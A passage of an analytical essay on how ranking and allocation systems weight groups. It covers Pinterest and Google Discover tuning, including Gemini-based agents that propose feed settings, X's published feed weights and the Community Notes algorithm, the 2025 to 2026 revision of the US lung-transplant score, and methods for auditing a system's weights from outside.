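With α at 0.24, saves rose by 0.66%, related views by 0.30%, and "successful sessions" (visits with at least one key positive action) by 0.13%. The gains seem to come from personalization. In a separate comparison, personalized weights raised saves by 0.12%, while giving everyone the average of the system's chosen weights lowered them by 0.24%.

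Zhou and colleagues also tried a different α for each of three groups of users. Core users had saved something on at least four of the last 28 days, casual users had been active on at least four of those days, and the third group was everyone else. The table shows the change from Pinterest's existing weights.

| Policy | Saves: core | Saves: casual | Saves: rest | Successful sessions: core | Successful sessions: casual | Successful sessions: rest |
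|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | −0.09% | +7.62% | +1.70% | +0.02% | −0.03% | −0.11% |
| Balanced | +0.36% | +3.36% | −1.42% | −0.01% | +0.09% | −0.09% |
| Favours related views | −0.11% | +1.90% | −2.44% | +0.04% | +0.32% | −0.03% |

The least active users had fewer successful sessions under all three policies. These drops are tiny and may be noise. They are also easy to miss, because the third policy raised successful sessions by 0.17% overall.

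The fall in saves is larger, and the estimates made before the live test wrongly predicted an increase. They predicted that the least active users would save 3.12% more under the balanced policy and 0.70% more under the third. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual changes in this group's saves, but that correlation is based on three policies, and a correlation can be high even when every prediction is too optimistic. A team that relied on the predictions would have believed that no group lost on either measure.

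### Language models that propose weights

Google uses language models for part of the search for good settings. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents, most of them running on Gemini, that tunes the news and media feed Google Discover. One agent reads the results of earlier tests and proposes new settings, with a written hypothesis for each. A second criticizes the proposals and drops the weaker ones. A third prepares live tests and collects the results, and two more extract lessons from them for the next round.

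People supply the target metrics and their priority, the metrics that must not fall, the allowed range for each parameter and the current settings. They also review each live test before it starts, although Wu and colleagues write that the system no longer requires human effort. The agents decide which values to try and tighten the allowed ranges as they learn, so people don't set all the limits on the search.

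The weights the agents set for merging several predictions into a final score raised two engagement metrics by 0.62% and 0.19%. When the agents tuned the settings for variety instead, a diversity metric rose by 3.43% with no loss of engagement. The agents also detected interactions between parameters that engineers had missed.

A written hypothesis gives reviewers a claim they can dispute, which a grid search does not, but it is still a prediction about metrics. An agent might write that a higher weight on one prediction will increase engagement, but that doesn't establish whether the people who engage most should count most. The people who chose the metrics have already decided that, perhaps without realizing it.

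### The weights X published

All these companies describe their methods without publishing the full list of weights. X has gone further, over three releases in 2026. On 20 January it published code for its "For You" feed, which predicted 15 kinds of action and combined them in a weighted sum. PPC Land (2026) found that the code left out the numerical weights and the ranking of advertisements, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity. The second release, on 15 May, explained the design but still left out the weights. In *X just open sourced its algorithm*, helloai summed it up as one transformer model with "a handful of pipes around it".

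On 13 August, X added a configuration file with its working weights, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), a marketing agency's guide, lists them in full. The positive weights match those in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), which takes them from Business Insider's reading of the code.

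| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 40 |
| Reply, quote or share by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −62 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −118 |
| Report | −234 | −468 |

X's formula multiplies each weight by the probability that the user will take that action. According to a comment in the file, the weights reflect how often an action happens as well as how much X values it. Many people therefore misread the weights when they concluded that a copied link is worth 40 likes. If a user has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.02 to the score and the link adds 0.01, so the like has twice the effect despite its far smaller weight. Rare negative actions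 can also matter a great deal, since a 0.1% chance of a report cancels out a 47% chance of a like.

The predictions are specific to each viewer, so a post that is likely to anger one group of users loses reach within that group but can still do well elsewhere. Other settings are closer to ordinary aggregation weights because they apply directly to groups of authors. Posts by people the viewer doesn't follow have their scores multiplied by 0.75, and a predicted reply has a weight of 20 instead of 5 if the viewer and the author follow each other. Antipov also mentions bonuses for new authors.

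Such weights can change quickly. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a reply was worth 27 reposts in the code that Twitter (now X) released in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the 2023 file had already changed once since its release. In August 2026, a reply was worth five reposts. Groups can also gain or lose influence by accident. In July 2026, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed an error that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts that users didn't follow.

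The August release is a real gain in transparency. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to explain their main ranking parameters, and X disclosed actual values. But according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, X withheld the trained numbers inside its prediction model, as well as the advertising auction. Without the predictions, nobody can calculate how much influence a group of users or authors has. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that X runs the code it published. Elon Musk, the company's owner, promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

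### Community Notes

X has been more open about Community Notes, the system that lets users add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm decides which ones everybody sees. X publishes the ratings as well as the code, so researchers can reproduce the decisions.

A majority vote would let the larger political side publish whatever it liked. The algorithm instead looks for notes that people rate well even though they usually disagree. It codes each rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and fits this model:

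predicted rating = baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for generous raters and low for harsh ones, so it addresses the harsh-grader problem, which remained unresolved in the agency's satisfaction scores. The viewpoint terms are positions on a single scale. Without being told who is on the left or right, the algorithm places two raters close together if they have tended to like the same notes. The product of a rater's and a note's viewpoint terms is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term is the approval left after accounting for the other terms, and it serves as the note's score.

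The optimizer sets all these terms to minimize prediction error plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the note and rater terms as on the viewpoint terms, so when viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the algorithm attributes their ratings mainly to viewpoint rather than to the note's quality. In the basic version of the rules, a note needs a score above 0.40 and a viewpoint term between -0.5 and 0.5 before X shows it to everyone.

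Suppose 90 raters from side A, each with viewpoint −1, and 10 from side B, each with viewpoint +1, rate two notes. All the raters are equally generous, and the baseline is 0.2. The penalties added to the average squared error are 0.15 on the note term and 0.03 on the note's viewpoint.

| | Helpful according to A | Helpful according to B | Overall approval | Note score | Viewpoint term | Published? |
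|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.24 | −0.53 | No |
| Note 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.43 | −0.13 | Yes |

Note 1 has more support but fails both tests. In this example, the note score equals a weighted sum of the two sides' ratings, with 53% of the weight on A and 47% on B. Without the penalties, each side would have exactly half, whatever its size. X's designers didn't specify a weight for either side, but they chose a model that makes the two sides count almost equally.

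The best argument for the design is that people who distrust each other can both have some confidence in an accepted note, and recruiting more raters doesn't help a large group get its notes accepted. If side A sent another 900 established raters to call Note 1 helpful, the note's approval would rise to 99% but its score would fall to 0.16. An editor who chose notes by hand might also produce a balanced selection, but outsiders couldn't rerun the editor's decisions.

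A drawback of the near-equal weights is that each rater on side B has about eight times as much influence on the score as a rater on side A. If one of the eight B raters who liked Note 2 changed their mind, the note's score would drop to 0.396 and it would stay hidden. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) studied this kind of weakness with simulated raters. The algorithm held back a substantial share of helpful notes and was highly sensitive to raters who favoured their own side. A minority of 5% to 20% of raters, rating in bad faith, could suppress the notes they targeted.

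The algorithm also protects only groups that differ along the scale it has found. A third group, C, might make up 10% of the raters on each political side and consist of people with a particular illness, who can see that a note about it is wrong. If everyone else rates the note helpful, C's objections lower its average rating by a tenth, and X publishes it with a score of about 0.50. A political minority of the same size had 47% of the weight, but C has 10% because its disagreement doesn't fall along the algorithm's scale.

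### Removing raters who disagree

After a first round of scoring, the algorithm checks how often each rater's judgments matched the final outcomes. It drops raters who matched less than about two thirds of the time and scores the notes again without them. X has good reasons to do this, because some raters click at random and others try to sabotage notes about politicians they support. Since a note needs approval from both sides to be published, an honest rater from either side should agree with most outcomes.

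The filter can still reduce a group's weight to zero. If the raters on side B match the outcome on 60% of notes, they all fall below the cutoff and lose their 47% of the weight in the second round. The algorithm treats their disagreement as a sign of poor judgment, as Dawid and Skene's method did with the minority who rated jokes differently.

Raters who know about the rule have a reason to protect their standing by matching their ratings to the decision they expect from the system. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found evidence of this pressure to conform in Community Notes. The pressure matters because the algorithm uses agreement between opponents as its evidence that a note is good. In the example, if five of the ten B raters called Note 1 helpful only because they expected it to be published, its score would rise from 0.24 to just over 0.40 and its viewpoint term would shrink to −0.36.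 X would then publish it as a note that both sides support, even though all ten B raters thought it unhelpful.

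## What happens when the weights are set in public?

Platforms choose their weights in private, even when they publish them afterwards as X did. The United States sets the weights for allocating donated lungs more openly. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which manages the national waiting list under federal oversight, publishes the weights, many of the simulations behind them and summaries of the meetings where people argue about them. In November 2025 its board changed the weights against the advice of its lung committee.

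The weights apply to attributes of patients, but several of these attributes define groups. One is being under 18, and others help people with blood type O, short people, and "sensitized" people, whose antibodies would attack most donors' organs.

### The composite score

When a donor's lungs become available, a computer scores every compatible candidate out of 100, and the highest scorer should get the first offer. A rating scale rates the candidate from 0% to 100% on each attribute, and the computer multiplies each rating by that attribute's weight. Miller (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, gives the example of a candidate with an urgency rating of 75.608%, who gets 18.902 points for urgency if its weight is 25.

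The table shows the weights that took effect in March 2023 and those that replaced them in May 2026, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

| Attribute | Who gains from it | 2023 weight | 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | People likely to die soon without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant survival | People likely to live long after one | 25 | 23.61 |
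| Blood type | People whose blood type few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | Sensitized people | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | People whom few donors' lungs fit | 5 | 4.72 |
| Age under 18 | Children | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past living donation | People who once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | People near the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

Each weight is the maximum number of points an attribute can contribute. An adult who has never donated an organ cannot earn the points for age or donation, which left 75 points available in a comparison of two such adults in 2023. Placement efficiency accounted for 10 of those points, or 13%. It now accounts for 20%.

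### Asking people about the weights

The old rules sorted candidates into 36 classes and ranked people only within each class. A patient 249 nautical miles from the donor with an identical blood type came before a much sicker patient 251 miles away whose type was only compatible, because the first zone ended at 250 miles. Researchers found the points formula that best reproduced the old rankings. For lungs from adult donors, that formula put 81% of the weight on proximity, 10% on medical priority, 5% on blood type and 4% on age. Nobody had written down the 81% weight, and Miller notes that it was very different from what people said they wanted.

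The lung committee, which includes clinicians and patient representatives, had asked 196 respondents to compare attributes in pairs, and a formula turned their answers into weights. Miller dates the exercise from 31 August 2019 to 1 October 2020, but cites the results as "Summer 2020", so 2019 is probably an error for 2020. Respondents generally gave priority to children, survival before and after transplant, and patients who are hard to match. They ranked efficiency lower, except for those from organ procurement organizations, which recover organs and find recipients for them.

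Those organizations do the extra work when a lung travels far, so their answers may reflect experience, self-interest or both. In *WeBuildAI*, the participants' average answers determined the groups' voting power. The lung committee used its exercise to help choose which weights to simulate, but kept the decision for itself.

Averaging can disadvantage minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines a proposal to express each person's ethical views as a list of weights and average the lists. It assumes two groups, with everyone in a group holding the same views. When the groups disagree about a case, the minority gets its way less often than its share of the population would imply, and less often still as the groups' views move apart.

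The reason is geometric. Each list of weights can be treated as an arrow. If all arrows are the same length and cases are spread evenly in every direction, a 30% minority wins 26% of disputes when the groups' arrows are at right angles, but only 13% when they are 150 degrees apart. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's arrow mostly shortens the average and hardly turns it.

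Strategic answers make things worse, because a majority that knows how far the minority will pull the average can exaggerate in the other direction by just enough to cancel the pull. Feffer and colleagues found that when both groups answer strategically there may be no stable outcome, and when there is one, the majority wins every dispute. They discuss using the median instead, or picking a person at random to decide. For a single number, such as the weight on distance, nobody can pull the median towards their own preference by exaggerating, but a united minority of 30% might not move it at all. The lung committee avoided these problems by not adopting the survey's weights mechanically, which also means the 196 respondents did not set the policy.

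### What the optimizer contributed

The committee predicted deaths, travel and access to transplants with a simulator that replays past donors and patients under new rules. The simulator is slow, so committees had usually tested only a few options at a time. Redesigning kidney allocation took a decade and simulations of well over 30 options.

*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, describes a faster method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed with the network's contractor. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights, simulated each set 20 times, and fitted simple formulas that predict 47 outcomes from the weights. An optimizer could then use the formulas instead of the simulator to search for weights.

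To study distance, they had the optimizer minimize deaths on the waiting list while keeping the median journey below a limit, and repeated the search with different limits. People had already settled much of the rest. Survival before and after transplant had to count equally, as the committee had asked, and children had a fixed weight of 20%. The optimizer also could not increase the differences in transplant rates between blood types or height groups. The resulting curve of deaths against distance bent at an efficiency weight of about 10%. Deaths rose quickly above that weight, and longer journeys saved few additional lives below it.

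The team tested different weights for giving children priority, and for each one searched for the lowest transplant rate children could get under any combination of the other weights. A weight of about 10% was enough to guarantee children aged 11 and under the access they already had, and the guaranteed rate levelled off once the weight reached 15% to 20%. The committee chose 20%, the cautious end of that range, because survey respondents had made children one of their highest priorities.

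The team also built a dashboard for the network. In *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023) show a user asking for the fewest possible deaths, a median journey of at most 200 nautical miles, and no drop in the transplant rate for young children. Within seconds, the algorithm returned weights that cut simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. The algorithm learned these weights, but people had chosen the targets and could reject the result. For the actual policy, the committee set the weights itself after seeing the curves.

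It first asked the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which maintains the simulator, to test efficiency weights of 10%, 15% and 20% on more recent patients. The table gives results over two simulated years, with equal weights on survival before and after transplant.

| Outcome | Old rules | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 | 283 | 236 |
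| Lungs expected to travel by air | 81% | 79% | 73% | 69% |

Cutting the weight from 20% to 15% avoids 11 deaths and adds 47 miles to the median journey. Cutting it again to 10% avoids 9 more deaths and adds another 70 miles. Returns diminish, as the MIT team had found, but the arithmetic doesn't determine where to stop. The committee made that judgment when it chose 10%. It also rejected an option that gave urgency twice the weight of post-transplant survival and had only 231 deaths on the waiting list. Giving the two equal weight did best when the simulations combined survival before and after transplant.

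The optimizer influenced the committee, which adopted weights the optimizer had highlighted. But a committee with other priorities could have used the same curves to defend 15%.

The team acknowledged that the simulator can miss changes in behaviour, because it assumes that hospitals accept and decline organs as they did under the old rules. The MIT version used patients from 2009 to 2011 and, as Miller notes, had no data on antibodies. At a weight of 10%, its median journey was about 175 nautical miles, half the registry's figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the patients were different, but anyone who relied on the MIT figure would have been badly prepared for the travel that followed.

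### Lungs that skip the list

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, concludes that the score appears to have improved access for short candidates, women and some sensitized patients. It also reports longer journeys and more allocation out of sequence, which happens when a lung goes to someone without first being offered to everyone ranked above them.

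Published weights have less effect on who gets a lung when lungs are allocated out of sequence. This happened with about 15% of lungs in 2024, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network. The published weights did not determine who received those lungs, so a patient who had checked every number in the formula could still lose a lung to someone with a lower score.

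HRSA suspected that the new score had made the list harder to work through. OPTN (2025), a summary of the lung committee's 30 October meeting, reports that the median number of transplant programs among the first 25 candidates had risen from about 8 to 15. Each program has time to consider an offer, and a representative of the procurement organizations said it could take more than 11 hours to reach the twentieth candidate. HRSA's data showed more out-of-sequence allocation when the top of the list included more programs. HRSA's representative later said that compliance had fallen where the new score had changed allocation most, particularly in the Northeast and Midwest.

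Committee members had doubts about this explanation. Most skipping happened near the top of the list, before staff would have had to contact many programs, and a few procurement organizations accounted for most cases. Some cases followed a late refusal, when there was little time to find another recipient. HRSA's representative replied that staff who see many programs ahead may go straight to one that is likely to accept. That could well be right, but the same correlation would appear if the score had no effect and procurement organizations had picked up bad habits at the same time.

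### The vote of November 2025

The committee first recommended faster offers, closer monitoring of the organizations that skipped most often, and more simulations. It opposed any change to the score that was expected to increase deaths on the waiting list. It met again on 17 November to consider three new distance scales, each paired with an efficiency weight.

Under the second scale, a candidate between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles away would drop to a quarter of the efficiency points. In the simulations reported in the summary of that meeting (OPTN, 2025), combining this scale with a weight of 15% shortened the median journey by about 100 miles and reduced the number of programs among the first 25 candidates from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, though within the margin of error, and transplant rates fell slightly for children and the shortest candidates.

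Twelve members voted for no change while monitoring continued, and the summary shows no votes for any of the three new scales. The vice chair then asked which scale they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine picked the second scale with a weight of 15%, and three abstained.

Three days later, the board adopted 15% by 30 votes to 2. According to the board's summary (OPTN, 2025), the committee had "unanimously expressed discomfort" with changing the system at that point. Patient groups are therefore justified in calling the opposition unanimous, but the committee had also supplied the 15% figure, as the least bad of three options it didn't want.

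The board used its emergency procedure, which allows a change to take effect before the public comments on it. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, according to one of the comments OPTN published. The comment period ran from 20 May to 3 July, as OPTN (2026) announced at the board's May meeting.

Arguing for action, HRSA's representative told the committee that the scoring system was designed to be adjusted when problems emerged, and that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list, a figure not specific to lungs. The representative also said that the network now faced legal liability and growing legal costs. The predicted rise in deaths was small and partly speculative, because the simulator assumed that everyone followed the list.

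The strongest argument against urgency came from HRSA's own data, which showed out-of-sequence allocation falling close to its level before the 2023 score. Board members discussed whether the improvement would last once scrutiny eased. That worry is reasonable, but the few more months of monitoring the committee had asked for would have helped settle it.

### How five points reorder two patients

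To make room for the extra five points, the board multiplied every other weight by 85/90, so a weight of 25 became 23.61. Suppose two adults are waiting for the same lungs. One is far from the donor, very ill and hard to match. The other is nearby, less ill and likely to live somewhat longer after a transplant. Their distance ratings are 30% and 80%, held fixed here although the board also changed the distance scale.

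| Points for | Distant patient, 2023 | Nearby patient, 2023 | Distant patient, 2026 | Nearby patient, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 10.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Post-transplant survival | 18.0 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 19.8 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 8.0 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Placement efficiency | 3.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| **Total** | **39.0** | **38.0** | **38.5** | **40.3** |

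The distant patient would have received the first offer in 2023 but receives the second offer in 2026, though neither patient's condition has changed. With these distance ratings, the nearby patient now ranks above any distant patient whose lead on the other attributes was between 5 and 7.9 points under the old weights. The weight on efficiency rose by half, but it rose by 59% relative to the other weights because they fell.

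A proportional cut is only one way to find five points, though it looks neutral because it keeps the other attributes' weights in the same ratio to one another. When the committee had the registry simulate a 15% weight in 2021, it took all five points from the two survival attributes and left the weights for children and hard-to-match patients unchanged. Neeraj Sinha, in a comment to the board, asked for the change to be reversed, but proposed that if 15% stayed, all five points should come from the weight for children, which would fall from 20 to 15. Parents of children on the waiting list might object, but the MIT analysis gives this proposal some support, because children's guaranteed access levelled off at a weight somewhere between those two figures.

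### What the critics said

In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, wrote to the network to object that the board had overridden its experts without a clear explanation and had not involved patients. They also argued that out-of-sequence allocation had largely resolved itself, and that the new weights would increase deaths among patients who are hardest to match. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation later joined the campaign, according to the foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*.

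Two doctors who direct the lung transplant program at Tampa General Hospital commented that older patients with scarred lungs already score poorly on long-term survival and often depend on distant donors. They added that programs unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers. Sinha pointed out that transplant rates for blood type O had fallen unexpectedly after March 2023, and that the network had corrected the score that September, then cut the same points again. He also took the nearly six months between the vote and the change as evidence that there had been no emergency.

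On the last day, OPTN published a comment from Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a laboratory that tests donor-recipient compatibility. He wrote that he could find no modelling of the change's effect on highly sensitized patients. The Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome Network explained why this matters for its members. Their rare disease causes lung scarring and severe bleeding, and they often need platelet transfusions, which can leave them with antibodies that rule out most donors. A Cleveland Clinic study supports the general concern. Jarrod Dalton, one of the study's researchers, said in a news release quoted by RT Magazine that giving proximity more importance may have a greater effect on patients with fewer compatible donors.

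It is harder to know how many patients the change has harmed. The registry's representative had warned the committee that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a small increase to show up quickly. Patients might also wait longer and be sicker by the time of surgery without dying on the list, and the main statistic would miss that harm. The representative also thought the change could even increase skipping, if hospitals looked for other ways to get lungs for short patients and those with type O blood.

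### What publicity secured

Because the weights were public, critics could point out that blood type had lost 0.28 points, and Sinha could answer with a different set of numbers.

Critics also knew who had decided, because the board's summary lists the members present and the totals for and against, although not how each person voted. Darren Lahrman, one of the members listed, is also executive director of LifeLink of Florida, an organ procurement organization. Even after the vote was published, LifeLink submitted a comment under his name in July 2026 that accepted the board's authority but asked it to explain why it had departed from the committee's recommendation.

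The objections are on record too, but their number is a poor guide to public opinion because nearly 350 comments came through the Lung Transplant Foundation's website, and many repeat the same paragraphs. Only the comments with a new fact, such as the link between platelet transfusions and antibodies, add something.

Although the weights were set in public, patients did not get a hearing before the new weights applied to them, or the data to judge the result. At a board meeting on 5 June 2026, a member asked for figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, partly to evaluate the lung change, and HRSA's representative said that the tool was still in development (OPTN, 2026). Even with those figures, the effect of the new weights would be hard to separate from a decline that began before them.

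The board still has to decide whether to keep the change. In August it discussed a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, according to its agenda (OPTN, 2026), but no final vote on the lung weights appears to have been published by early December. Under the November resolution, the emergency change expires in May 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it first.

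## Can an outsider find out which weights a system applies?

Critics of the lung score could look up every weight in it. Most people who want to know a system's weights have less information, and what they can find out depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can enter inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including the numbers inside it, and with grey-box access, only part of it. Outside-the-box access means having information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as its source code, training data and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). A formula that the operator discloses counts as outside-the-box access.

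### With the formula

A weight multiplies a score, so its effect depends on how much the score varies. The variance of a score is the square of its standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average), and the variances of independent scores add. If two independent scores each have a weight of 0.5 and their standard deviations are 1 and 3, the first contributes 0.5² × 1² = 0.25 to the variance of the total, and the second contributes 0.5² × 3² = 2.25. The second score accounts for 90% of the variance, although the weights are equal. If the scores measure two groups' satisfaction with various options, a group that rates every option about the same has little influence on which one is chosen.

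Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, propose a general measure of a score's importance, which they call its main effect. It is the fraction by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if somebody could hold that score fixed:

main effect = variance of the average total at each value of the score / variance of the total

If the average total changes linearly with a score, that score's main effect equals the square of its correlation with the total. The two independent scores above have main effects of 0.1 and 0.9.

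Correlations between scores make it harder to find out which weights a system applies. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to professors' publications, teaching and administrative work. All three scores vary equally, but those for teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The main effect of publications is then 0.23, while teaching and administration have 0.66 each. A researcher could reasonably complain that publications had become dispensable despite their equal weight.

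In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo applied the measure to six published indices and found that the written weights were often a poor guide to importance. In the 2008 university ranking from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, employers' opinions had a written weight of 10% but 24% of the influence, while the ratio of staff to students had a weight of 20% and only 9% of the influence. These shares of influence are main effects rescaled to add up to 100%. Some of any such gap comes from the measure itself, which squares the weights. But with independent scores of equal variance, squaring would have reduced the employers' share to about 4%, so it can't explain the rise to 24%.

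The four components of the 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11% to 33%, yet their main effects all fell between 0.78 and 0.84. This is because countries that do well on one component tend to do well on the others. The 2010 version had three equally weighted components, and their main effects were also nearly equal. In a sustainability index, two components with the same weight had main effects of 0.64 and 0.06.

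Changing the weights does not always give each component its stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would do so in the five indices that use a weighted sum. In four of them, at least one weight would have to be negative, so the index would take points away for good performance on that component.

The main effect can overstate how much a group's preferences count when its ratings correlate with another group's. If group A has all the weight and group C has none, but their ratings have a correlation of 0.7, C's main effect is still 0.49, because C often gets what it wants by agreeing with A. C would lose this apparent influence if their tastes diverged. An older measure, which Stanley and Wang introduced in 1968, divides the covariance between a weighted score and the total by the variance of the total, so C gets zero. Paruolo and colleagues reject this measure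 because it can be negative, but zero is surely the better measure of how much C's preferences count.

Both measures can also understate a weight that matters to a few people. The 2023 lung score gave up to 5 points for having donated an organ and up to 10 for being near the donor's hospital. If one candidate in 1,000 is a past donor, donation adds about 0.025 to the variance of the scores. If candidates' distance ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, distance adds 9. Donation looks negligible by comparison, but those 5 points could move a past donor ahead of many other patients.

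An outsider who has the code and data as well as the formula can change one group's ratings, rerun the decision and see whether the result changes, as researchers can with Community Notes.

### With decisions and estimates of benefit

When nobody publishes a formula, the decisions themselves are evidence about the weights. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, infer weights from the order in which a policy ranks households for help. They assume that the policy puts first the households it considers most valuable to help, where

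value of helping a household = welfare weight × benefit to the household

A welfare weight is an aggregation weight on a household's well-being. Suppose a grant programme ranks a group A household that would gain 6 above a group B household that would gain 8, but below another group B household that would gain 10. If w is A's weight relative to B's, then 6w must lie between 8 and 10, so w is between 1.33 and 1.67. With thousands of households, such comparisons narrow the range much further. Real rankings contain mistakes, so Björkegren and colleagues look for the weights that make the observed ranking most likely.

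Someone who sees only that a programme ranks A's households ahead of B's can't tell whether it gives them more weight. If both would gain the same amount, A's weight must be higher. If A's households would gain more, equal weights could explain the ranking. If they would gain much more, A's weight could even be lower than B's.

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. The government randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in its evaluation to join in 1998, and the other 186 joined in 2000. The researchers compared the two groups of villages to estimate how much different kinds of family gained in consumption, child health and school attendance.

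Officials had ranked families by a poverty score. They first classified families as poor or not poor by income, then used a statistical procedure to approximate that classification from traits such as housing, occupation and language. Any extra weight on indigenous families was therefore implicit. In the table, zero means a trait makes no difference, and a positive number means more priority or weight. The figures are logarithms, so 0.1 is an increase of roughly 10%.

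| Trait | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Weight implied by the 1999 ranking | Weight implied by the 2003 ranking | Weight stated by residents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income 2.7 times as high | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| One more person in the household | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

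Indigenous families ranked much higher than otherwise similar families, but they also gained much more from the programme, especially in consumption. After allowing for these larger gains, the researchers found that the implied weight on indigenous families was about a sixth lower than on others. If the programme had weighted all families equally and valued the outcomes as before, the 0.606 in the table would have been 1.987.

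Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 to learn what the public wanted, asking them to choose between hypothetical households. The residents gave indigenous families slightly more weight than others. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, presents this as a mismatch that the government could now correct. The table suggests that the government had largely corrected it by 2003, when the implied weight on indigenous families was almost the same as in the 2023 survey. The government had revised the score to give older and smaller households more priority, so it may have changed the indigenous weight by accident.

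The method depends on what economists call an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some traits affect how much a family gains but not its weight. Björkegren and colleagues assume this about the detailed make-up of a household, such as how many women aged 20 to 34 live there. Families that differ only in such details have equal weights by assumption but gain different amounts, so their positions show how strongly the ranking responds to benefit. Without traits of this kind, an auditor could explain any ranking by weights alone. The assumption is plausible here, but if officials did favour families with young women, an auditor using the method could mistake that for a response to benefit.

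The evidence that indigenous families got no large bonus in weight is stronger than the evidence that they got a lower weight. The estimate turns positive, though still small beside the other weights, if the researchers measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms. It also turns positive if they use only the list of eligible families instead of the full ranking. If they leave out consumption, the weight is close to the raw priority.

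Using logarithms is itself a choice about whose gains count more. An extra 30 pesos adds 0.26 to the logarithm for someone who consumes 100 pesos a month, but only 0.10 for someone who consumes 300, so part of the priority for poor people appears in the measured "benefit" instead of in the weights. The agency had the same difficulty when it rescaled C's scores.

An implied weight also doesn't show what officials intended. They designed the score before they had the experiment's results, and they may have been wrong about who would gain.

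The method extends the inverse-optimum literature, in which economists take an existing income tax, assume that it is the best one for some set of welfare weights, and work out those weights. Economists in that literature infer how the weights vary with income alone, while Björkegren and colleagues allow them to vary with several traits and also estimate how much weight a policy gives to different outcomes.

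VoxDev suggests that civil society groups could run such audits without policymakers' permission. They would still need to know the decisions and have a credible estimate of who benefits. In Mexico, that estimate came from the government's own experiment. A platform that experiments on its users could estimate how much each group gains from a change in its feed, but outsiders usually can't.

### With only queries

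*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need black-box access at a minimum, because it provides evidence about the specific system under audit. Auditors can also repeat queries easily, which they could not do with a human decision-maker.

If the agency lets outsiders enter satisfaction scores, they can measure the weights as well as catch a false declaration. To find group A's weight, they enter two invented options. Option P gives A a satisfaction of 1 and every other group 0, while option Q gives every group the same satisfaction, q. Under a weighted sum, P's score is A's weight and Q's score is q, so the system switches from P to Q when q rises above A's weight. If the outsiders start with q at 0.5 and halve the remaining range each time, seven queries locate the weight to within 0.01.

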